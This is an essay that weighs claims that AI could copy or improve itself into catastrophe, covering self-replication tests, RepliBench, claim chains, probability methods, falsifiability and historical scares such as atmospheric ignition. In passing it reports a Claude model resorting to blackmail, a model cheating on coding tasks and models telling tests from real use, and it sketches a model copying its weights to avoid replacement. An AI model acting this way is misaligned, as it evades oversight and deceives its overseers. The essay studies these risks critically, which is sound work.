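# Evaluating claims that AI could copy or improve itself into catastrophe

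## What the claims say and where they came from

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe are based on the prediction that AI systems will copy themselves beyond human control, and others on the prediction that they will improve themselves too fast for anyone to respond. On 12 October 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic renewed the copying argument by warning that small models may be months away from spreading by themselves across household gadgets such as smart ovens and TV boxes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment behind the warning was "engineered to succeed" and still showed no self-replication.

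The two sides largely agreed on how the test was set up but disagreed about what such a test is evidence of. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Anthropic's own post had already stated that the target machines had an open port with no login, and that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by copying or improving itself, so both predictions are speculative claims, meaning that they rest on argument or indirect evidence because there are no observed cases. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told reporters that nobody yet knows how likely runaway copying is. In the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, she calls the likelihood "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

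### Copying and improving are separate claims

Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. It still counts if a person told the system to do it.

What counts as "itself" is less settled. A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. An AI agent adds another program that lets the model use tools. A copy that contains only this outer program and calls the original model over the internet stops working when someone switches that model off, whereas a copy that includes the weights can keep running. The benchmark paper *SOCK* (2025) proposed what its authors believed were the first formal definitions of self-replication for language models, so researchers had been reporting self-replication before they agreed on what it was. The dispute over Anthropic's test comes partly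 from the same ambiguity, because the model in charge stayed on its server while the copies went elsewhere.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help make new, more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to making the next ones. It differs from self-replication, which only produces copies of the same system.

Because of that difference, evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. A thousand copies of a mediocre model on a thousand TV boxes may be a nuisance, or even dangerous, but none of them is more capable than the original. A test in which a model installs itself on an unfamiliar device therefore doesn't show whether it could invent a better training method. An AI system could also improve without spreading, since a company could automate all of its AI research inside one data centre, on machines that it owns and can switch off. So a record of AI doing good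 research doesn't show whether the same AI could survive on a stranger's hardware.

The two claims are related. Programming skill helps an AI both copy and improve itself, so a general rise in ability should make each more likely. Copies could also do research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a scenario from Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, in which a company runs thousands or millions of copies of an AI scientist at once. But the company starts those copies on its own computers, which is ordinary business use of software. It would be self-replication only if the AI scientist installed the copies itself.

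### Where the two ideas came from

The idea of self-copying machines is older than the idea of self-improving ones. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build another machine like itself. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever a stored description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description. A control unit runs them one after the other and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then reproduce too. The design showed that self-reproduction is logically possible. His argument did not cover whether such a machine could find enough parts, or whether it would last long among people who wanted to get rid of it.

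I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic statement of the idea that AI could improve itself in 1965. Thorstad quotes the passage in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good calls the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

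The argument is a few lines long, gives no growth rate or date, and does not mention copying. "Unquestionably" is a strong word for a step that critics reject because each better machine might be harder to design than the last.

Later writers described how AI might improve itself and how quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularizing the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and perhaps coining it, in work from 2001 and 2008. Yudkowsky imagined a program that rewrites its own code and so gets better at rewriting it. In one of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 models, as Thorstad reports, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it happened within minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if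 it took months or years, and he thought it highly likely that one of the two would happen.

By 2017 the two ideas were appearing together. The Asilomar AI Principles, which many leading AI researchers signed that year, called for strict controls on systems designed to self-improve or self-replicate. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included the self-improvement claim in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it assesses the risks of new models. An article in Transformer quotes the framework's warning of a "concentrated burst of capability gains" that could exceed people's ability to anticipate and react. The article also reports that the automation of AI research is a key concern in a White House security memorandum and the European Union's AI Act, and that the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, among others, have called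 autonomous replication and improvement a threat to human existence.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that within a year AI might take over "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. OpenAI wrote in the same month that it did not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely, though it kept the goal. (RSI is the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement.)

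### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press found that AI companies mean different things by the phrase (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times). It has at least three meanings in current use.

In the loosest sense of recursive self-improvement, any feedback from AI to AI research qualifies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that in this sense it has been going on for years, because programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Cunningham and colleagues add that almost any technology in history has contributed to its own improvement this way. A useful measure of the feedback is uplift, the increase in research or engineering output due to using AI. A team that finishes ten experiments a week with AI and would have finished eight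 without it has an uplift of 25 per cent.

A stricter meaning is full automation, in which AI does all the work of designing its successor. Favaro and Clark, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, defined the term roughly this way in 2026.

In claims about catastrophe, "self-improvement" means runaway growth. Automation alone is not enough for that. A fully automated laboratory might produce improvements at a steady pace, or at a slowing one if the easy ideas run out.

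People can easily shift from one meaning to another without noticing. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The company says this means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The figure is good evidence of feedback at a laboratory still well short of full automation, but it doesn't show whether runaway growth will follow. A headline that says "recursive self-improvement has begun" could be true of the feedback and still lead readers to believe that runaway growth has begun.

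For this reason Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, drop the phrase from their analysis and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Their test uses elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. In their simplest model, the input is the current level of AI algorithms, and the output is the amount of improvement that a fixed number of researchers find per year.

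Suppose that algorithms become twice as good. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers now find about 1.4 times as much improvement per year, but the percentage growth rate falls by nearly a third because they are starting from algorithms that are twice as good. With an elasticity of 1.5, they find about 2.8 times as much, and the growth rate rises by two fifths. The growth rate rises only if the elasticity is above one. Elasticities can change, so an acceleration may sustain itself for a while and then fade.

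An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration strong enough to carry AI far past human ability in a short time. Some economists, including Cunningham's group, use the term only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Philosophers usually use a weaker definition. Thorstad, for example, cites David Chalmers's description of a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

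### The claim chain

The claim that AI could copy itself into catastrophe and the claim that it could improve itself into catastrophe each depend on a claim chain, a series of steps that must all hold for the claim to be true. The steps have the same names in both chains, but what must happen at each step differs. The examples in the table are invented.

| Step | Copying | Improving |
|---|---|---|
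| Capability | Told to install itself on an unfamiliar computer, a model gets a working copy running there. | Told to make training cheaper, a model finds a method that works. |
| Propensity | A model with a bookkeeping job copies itself to a second server unasked. | A model with one bug to fix starts redesigning its successor unasked. |
| Opportunity | Many TV boxes sit online with no password. | A company gives the model computing power and lets it run experiments. |
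| Sustained growth | Each copy makes more than one new copy before somebody deletes it. | Each better model speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. |
| Failure of human response | Copies appear faster than owners and internet providers can remove them. | Regulators finish assessing a model when its third successor is already at work. |
| Harm | The copies shut down hospital computers across a continent. | A system far abler than its operators takes control of power grids. |

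Capability is what a system can do when somebody tells it to try, while propensity is how likely it is to do something without being told to. Kurtzer's objection was partly that Anthropic had explicitly told its programs to spread, so their spreading could show capability but not propensity.

A person can supply the propensity that a system lacks, however. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI running wild than about criminals who order AI agents to attack. If someone gives such an order, the copying chain doesn't depend on the system's own propensity. The improving chain hardly depends on it at this stage either, because companies openly instruct their models to do AI research. Propensity matters in that chain mainly later, when people try to stop or redirect the system and it may not comply.

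An AI model that can do each step of copying itself may still fail at the whole task. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench tests for the UK's AI Security Institute, split the task into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on new computers, and staying there for a long time. The models they tested succeeded at many components, but the team judged that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication. An end-to-end test, in which the system must complete a whole task in one run, is harder to pass. If a task has ten stages and a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each, it completes the whole run only about 35 per cent of the time. Anthropic's small models also handled individual steps but struggled with the full sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without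 access to data centres*.

Sustained growth through copying depends on the reproduction number, a measure from epidemiology. Here it is the average number of new working copies that one copy produces before somebody removes it. A population grows only if this number is above one. After ten rounds, 100 copies would become about 620 with a reproduction number of 1.2, but would shrink to about 11 with a reproduction number of 0.8. A model could therefore pass every laboratory test of copying and still die out in the world if defenders delete copies slightly faster than the copies multiply.

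Opportunity depends heavily on who holds the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Nolan notes that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down, whereas no company controls where a small open-weight model runs. The response to runaway copies would therefore fail because they were scattered and could not be shut down centrally, even if they spread slowly. The response to runaway improvement would fail because it came too late, even if the model was running in a known location.

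### Which evidence bears on which step

Laboratory tests most directly measure capability. They can also measure propensity if the researcher gives a model an unrelated task and watches whether it copies itself anyway. They are evidence about opportunity only to the extent that the test network resembles real ones, and using machines without a login makes the test easier than real conditions.

Company records, such as the share of research tasks that an AI system completes, provide evidence about capability and opportunity in the improving chain. Unlike tests, they come from real work, but the company decides what to publish and has products to sell. The Otago Daily Times reported that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post on copying. That suspicion applies at least as well to company figures that outsiders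 cannot check.

Field records describe events outside the laboratory. They include incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had asked for, and the spread and removal of ordinary computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The incidents provide evidence about propensity. The worm records are more informative about copying than about improving, because they provide evidence about opportunity, the reproduction number and how well people respond.

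Growth models address little beyond sustained growth. They turn a vague question about acceleration into a condition on measurable quantities, so their conclusions are only as good as the measurements. Philosophical argument covers more of the chain but gives no magnitudes. It can provide reasons to expect a propensity, such as that a system with almost any goal has some reason to keep itself running. It can also help check whether one step follows from another, as with Good's inference from better machines to an intelligence explosion.

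Historical comparison mainly informs questions about human response and harm, by showing what people did about earlier dangers and how often the feared outcome occurred. It depends on choosing cases similar enough to AI, and that choice is always open to dispute. Forecasts can attach a probability to any step or to the whole chain. They add no new observations, since forecasters work from the same tests, records and arguments as everyone else, but they show how informed people weigh that material. Catastrophic harm has the least evidence of any step because researchers cannot safely produce it in a laboratory.

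## How to judge a claim about something that has never happened

People who disagree about whether AI could copy or improve itself into a catastrophe often disagree first about how much evidence is enough and who has to produce it.

### Who has to prove what

Sceptics usually begin with the maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of academic papers on AI and existential risk, quotes Thorstad applying the maxim to the intelligence explosion. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay posted on an effective altruism forum, applies the maxim to every claim that AI poses such a risk. Its author wants studies that have held up under criticism and replication, the sort of evidence that justifies public policy.

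Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes the maxim precise. The new odds of a claim are the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If someone starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and then learns of a laboratory result that is ten times as likely if the claim is true, the odds become 1 to 100. Reaching even odds from the same start would take evidence a thousand times as likely if the claim is true, or three independent results that are each ten times as likely.

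It is hard to decide what odds to start with. Comparing AI with earlier inventions, none of which ended civilization, gives low odds of catastrophe, while comparing it with the arrival of humans among less intelligent animals gives much higher ones. The maxim doesn't help us choose between these comparisons, and much of the dispute about evidence is really about that choice.

The maxim is also a rule about what to believe, while governments have to decide what to do. People insure their houses even though they don't expect them to burn down. If a precaution costs £1 million and would halve the chance of a £1 billion loss, it pays for itself whenever that chance is above one in 500. Supporters of precaution add that proof of an unprecedented danger may not come until the disaster happens.

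This reasoning goes wrong when the loss has no upper limit. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it justifies any expense, and the same is true of any other imagined doomsday. Precautions also cost money that could do good elsewhere. The Finnish author argues that the alternative to spending on AI risk is spending on causes backed by solid evidence. A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that better evidence for one cause doesn't show that it does more good. But the commenter accepted that people should discount very uncertain estimates, and that many advocates of work on AI risk fail to do so.

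*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The more than 100 experts who contributed describe the evidence as uneven. It is robust for harms such as AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. They also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a test that finds no problem is less reassuring than it once was.

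The Finnish author objects that an earlier edition used the phrases "imminent AI advancements" and "impending risk" while stating that the evidence was limited. The complaint about wording was fair, but the dilemma is no easier to escape in the 2026 edition, which sets it out without either phrase.

### Why the evidence may be missing

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof favours whoever controls the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure, and the companies that would face regulation pay for much of the research. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986.

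Casper and his co-authors compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's calls for more evidence on smoking. The comparison is weak for claims about something that has never happened. When a cancer doctor urged the US Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence", smokers had been dying of lung cancer for decades and researchers could count the deaths. The ozone layer is closer to the AI case, because scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and the prediction led people to look. But the alarm turned out to be justified in both cases, and a fair comparison must also include false alarms.

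Companies can also have a commercial interest in playing up danger. Bareis and colleagues point out that AI companies can use talk of uncontrollable AI to attract attention and raise their own value. A company's warnings therefore need the same checking as its reassurances.

The most useful part of the *Pitfalls* paper is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a certain kind of model. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or document how they would shut a system down. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce evidence. One objection is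 that this evidence might lead to stricter regulation later. They answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people.

Mandatory incident reports are as useful to a sceptic who suspects that companies exaggerate the danger as to a believer who suspects that they conceal it. This removes much of the dispute about the burden of proof for measures that have few drawbacks. The dispute remains for measures with serious drawbacks, such as a ban on open-weight models, which would take useful tools away from many people.

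### How "if" turns into "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann identified a different fault in 2007, while writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement. An author grants in one sentence that some technology might be possible, then in the next treats it as a fact that demands attention now. Bareis and his co-authors quote Nordmann's name for this, a "radical foreshortening of the conditional".

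Someone might write, "If AI systems could copy themselves faster than people delete them, we would lose control of the internet. How should governments prepare for that loss?" Nobody has given a reason to think that the copies would outpace the deletions, but the writer assumes it in the second sentence. Sceptics can make the same mistake. One might say that if language models only imitate text, they cannot pursue goals, and then dismiss propensity tests as pointless because models have no goals.

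It is reasonable to think through what would happen if something were true. People in a fire drill practise what they would do if the building were on fire, without coming to believe that it is. The mistake is to drop the "if" from a conclusion that depends on it.

Readers can easily forget the condition when a claim is told as a story. The Finnish author criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, because its events seem likely when each follows naturally from the last, but a story with a different ending could read just as naturally. Psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one, even though each added detail makes the story less probable because it could turn out false.

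### Multiplying along a chain

One way to judge such a claim is to give each step in the argument a probability and multiply them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written in 2021 for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

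| Premise, in brief | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its strategic situation and beats the best humans at important tasks. | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it. | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
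| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. His premises don't require runaway copying or an intelligence explosion, so neither figure is the probability of either event. An evaluator could still apply the same procedure to a catastrophe claim of either kind, using capability, propensity and the rest as the steps.

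Readers can use the table to see exactly where they disagree with its author. Anyone who halves the third probability halves the total. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises reached totals from far below 1 per cent to above 75 per cent, so the method identified which premises they disagreed on but did not bring them to agreement.

Critics of the method say it can produce totals that are much too low. One cause is correlation between the steps. Multiplying is valid if each probability already assumes the earlier steps, as Carlsmith's do, but people find it hard to think that way and may judge each step on its own. Six steps that each seem to have a 50 per cent chance give a total of 1.6 per cent if they are treated as independent. But they might all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether AI research gets easier or harder as it advances. Suppose the fact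 is equally likely to go either way, and each step has a 90 per cent chance in one case and a 10 per cent chance in the other. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all six is about 27 per cent.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. If two independent routes each have a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10 per cent. In the copying chain, a low estimate for unprompted copying would not cover criminals who order a system to spread.

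Yudkowsky calls a related error the multiple-stage fallacy. People avoid giving any step a probability near 100 per cent, so an analyst can get almost any low total by adding steps. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 described six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver reckoned that with an even chance at each hurdle, Trump had about a 2 per cent chance overall.

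One wrong forecast doesn't refute a method, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. But the arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's complaint is sound. Splitting an 80 per cent step into three, and cautiously giving each part 80 per cent, cuts the estimate for the whole step to 51 per cent without any new information. Shortening the chain can make the estimate too high, because any step left out is treated as certain. A sensible check is to estimate the conclusion directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

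### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for the chance that it isn't. They had in mind cases such as the safety reviews of particle colliders, which put the risk of disaster extremely low. Their formula is:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

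X is the disaster, and A means the risk argument is sound. P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, is usually the only figure anyone publishes. P(X|not A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument has a serious flaw.

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but such arguments are seriously flawed one time in a thousand, and if this one is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. Multiplying the chance of a flaw by the risk if there is one gives one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

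A flawed safety argument doesn't mean that disaster follows. If the risk of disaster when the argument is flawed were only one in a million, the total risk would be about two in a billion. The total depends on that risk, P(X|not A), which nobody has worked out, so people can choose a value that suits them. But the formula does show that nobody can justify a one-in-a-billion figure with an argument that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, unless they have separate grounds for thinking the disaster very unlikely.

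The same allowance applies to arguments that catastrophe is likely. If an argument implies a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe but has only a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and the risk is 1 per cent if it is unsound, the overall risk is about 28 per cent. Moderate estimates move less. Carlsmith's 5 per cent would fall to 3 per cent if his argument had a 50 per cent chance of being sound and the risk was 1 per cent if it was unsound.

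### Whether anyone could prove the claims false

How far to trust an argument depends partly on whether anybody can test it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that nobody can test the best-known argument for AI catastrophe. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and, as they note at the start, critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

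Barnett and his fellow Mechanize founders ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker AI systems. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. They find no such predictions in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so they call its theory "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present-day behaviour as evidence, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and his colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human, so these cases fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives.

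This exchange gives neither side much support. Observations can distinguish between the two theories only if someone has said beforehand how an alien drive would differ from a human one, and the cases on the list came before any such prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that tests on weaker systems settle little, because engineers can try out a safety method only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and the method must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. The Mechanize essay answers that there is a long stretch in between, in which AI could resist control in some circumstances but not others. It gives Microsoft as an example of something that is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. Developers have made language models far more obedient by releasing them, then finding and fixing faults, and the essay predicts that this will continue.

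In a discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, in which case logical argument would be the only advance warning. The same reader complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. Another said that an AI's preferences need not be alien for it to be dangerous, since a single human with overwhelming power would be dangerous too.

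Defenders of the doom argument also say that falsifiability is relative, because a prediction tests a theory only against a rival that predicts something else. If both camps expect AI to become steadily more capable and mostly well behaved for some years, events in those years will not show which camp is right, so the optimists' view is as hard to test as the pessimists'.

That is true, but it doesn't support near-certainty. Saying that catastrophe is a real possibility nobody can yet rule out takes only modest theory. But someone who claims to be 99 per cent sure of it, based on a deep understanding of how minds work, should be able to derive at least one surprising prediction about today's AI systems. So should an optimist who is equally sure that fixing problems gradually will always be enough.

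Claims about copying and self-improvement are easier to test than the thesis about alien preferences, because people can try to measure the reproduction number of AI copies and the elasticity of AI research before any disaster. Someone who expects runaway copying can say now what reproduction number, on what kind of network, would change their mind.

### Whether policy should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject probabilities of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy. Casper and colleagues quote their book *AI Snake Oil*, which calls the whole idea of estimating such a probability "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate it. In a 2024 essay, the two explain that insurers get probabilities by counting past cases, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physical theory. They argue that human extinction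 by AI has no past cases and no such theory, so any estimate rests on personal judgement.

Some forecasters who rely on judgement have excellent records on elections and wars, which anybody can check. But nobody can use track records to tell whether a forecaster who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance is more accurate than one who gives it 0.01 per cent, because neither will ever have a long enough record on events that rare. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across the whole range of beliefs about the risk. Bareis and colleagues worry that saying a measure would cut the risk by a given percentage sounds objective but also implies that somebody ought to adopt it.

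One reply is that a minister who declines to state a probability and does nothing has still acted as though the risk were low, and critics would find that assumption easier to challenge if it were written down. The lack of data undermines very low estimates as much as high ones. In the forum discussion of the Mechanize essay, a sceptic put the chance that one being would come to dominate all others within ten years below 0.001 per cent, and admitted that the figure was "just a guess".

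Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is strong when somebody uses one headline figure to justify an expensive law. It is weaker against probabilities for single steps, because people can check some of those against what happens, such as the probability that a model will pass a given end-to-end copying test by a given date. Their policy recommendations are also close to those of Casper and his co-authors, since rules that gather information are worth having at almost any estimate of the risk.

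### What a good study of AI behaviour needs

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine experimental research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

That earlier research produced striking anecdotes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who led a project to teach signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the video recordings and found that Nim was largely copying his teachers.

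Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Researchers rely too much on single episodes, often omit a control condition, and seldom spell out a theory of what scheming is. They also write that a model "wants" or "pretends" where a plainer description would do. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to avoid the mistakes that discredited the ape studies, but they do not conclude that AI systems are safe.

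Suppose a model reads a message saying that its operators will replace it, and then copies its weights to another server. To call this self-preservation, a researcher needs a control in which the model has the same files and tools but no message about replacement. If the model copies its weights just as often in the control, the message did not cause the copying. The researcher also needs to do many runs and report a count, because "it copied its weights in 12 of 300 runs" is more informative than "it tried to survive".

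Anecdotes are still useful. One well-documented case of a model installing a working copy of itself proves that this can happen, though it doesn't show how often it would. Controls help explain why a model copied itself, which matters for predicting when it will do so again but matters less to someone whose server already holds a copy.

Bareis and colleagues applied similar scrutiny to the academic literature. In September 2024 they searched two databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233 entries and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria. At least two of the three authors read each remaining paper. Some websites wrongly credit the review to Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance.

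They report that many papers define AI by comparison with humans, and that a considerable share bring in consciousness or sentience with little evidence that machines could have either. Calculated probabilities are very common. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. That omission matters for both chains because self-improving AI needs computing power that somebody has to build, and self-copying AI needs machines whose owners don't notice it.

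The review has limits. It uses words such as "many" and "almost no" instead of counts, so readers cannot tell how common each fault is. It leaves out blogs, books and unreviewed papers, although it acknowledges that most of the debate takes place there. The search also predates most of the copying tests and company records that are now central to the debate. The review concludes that the catastrophe scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures, but poor arguments for a danger are not evidence that the danger is small. Its findings are a good reason to distrust a paper that jumps from clever software to human extinction without considering physical requirements such as electricity.

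### A checklist

A reader can put these questions to any piece of evidence about copying or self-improvement, whichever side offers it:

1. Which step of the claim chain does it bear on, and is anyone using it to support a different step?
2. Does every "if" in the argument still appear in the conclusion?
3. Do the probabilities take account of links between steps, and of other routes to the same outcome?
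4. How likely is the argument to be flawed, and how large would the risk be in that case?
5. What result, named in advance, would make its supporters less confident?
6. If it is a study of behaviour, does it have a control, a count of runs and a plain description of what the system did?
7. Who gains if people believe it, and can outsiders check it?
8. What decision is it meant to support, and how costly would a mistake be in either direction?

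## How earlier warnings about new technologies turned out

Scientists have warned before that a new technology might cause an unprecedented catastrophe, and some of those warnings are old enough to compare with what happened. In the five cases below, the feared process would have fed itself once it started, as runaway AI copying or self-improvement would. Physicists ruled out two of the feared outcomes mainly by calculation, and biologists tested a third in the laboratory. Nobody settled the dispute over grey goo, and the one over mirror life has only just begun.

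### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The heat from that fusion would make more nitrogen fuse, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found weaknesses in the idea, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took it seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, one of the heads of the bomb project.

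The project was secret, so nobody outside it could demand proof. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates it to April 1946, nine months after the first bomb test.

For a fusion reaction to spread through the atmosphere, heated air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. The three physicists compared the two rates over a wide range of temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately assumed a rate that was probably far too high. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains, and the margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to burn up roughly a thousand tonnes of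 fissile material.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) called for further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support, and it mentioned a "distant probability" that air might burn in some less simple way. Eight years later, bomb designers at Los Alamos made the kind of mistake that such caveats allow for when they assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel of a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, would contribute almost nothing. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

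In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that nothing in Konopinski's analysis could have produced such a figure. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up.

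The caution cost some physicists' time and, as far as anyone has recorded, delayed nothing.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York prepared to open its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), newspapers reported that the machine might destroy the Earth. The scenario that physicists examined most closely had five steps, much like a claim chain. First, strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing particles called strange quarks, would have to be stable. Second, small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to be able to carry a negative charge. Third, the collider would have to make one. Fourth, the strangelet would have to survive while it slowed down in the surrounding matter. Fifth, it would have to absorb ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Kent reports that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments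 against the first three steps convincing.

Two groups also offered evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some hit as hard as the nuclei in the collider hit each other. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be gone. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to set limits on the risk, and their revised limits ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the chance of a quick catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million.

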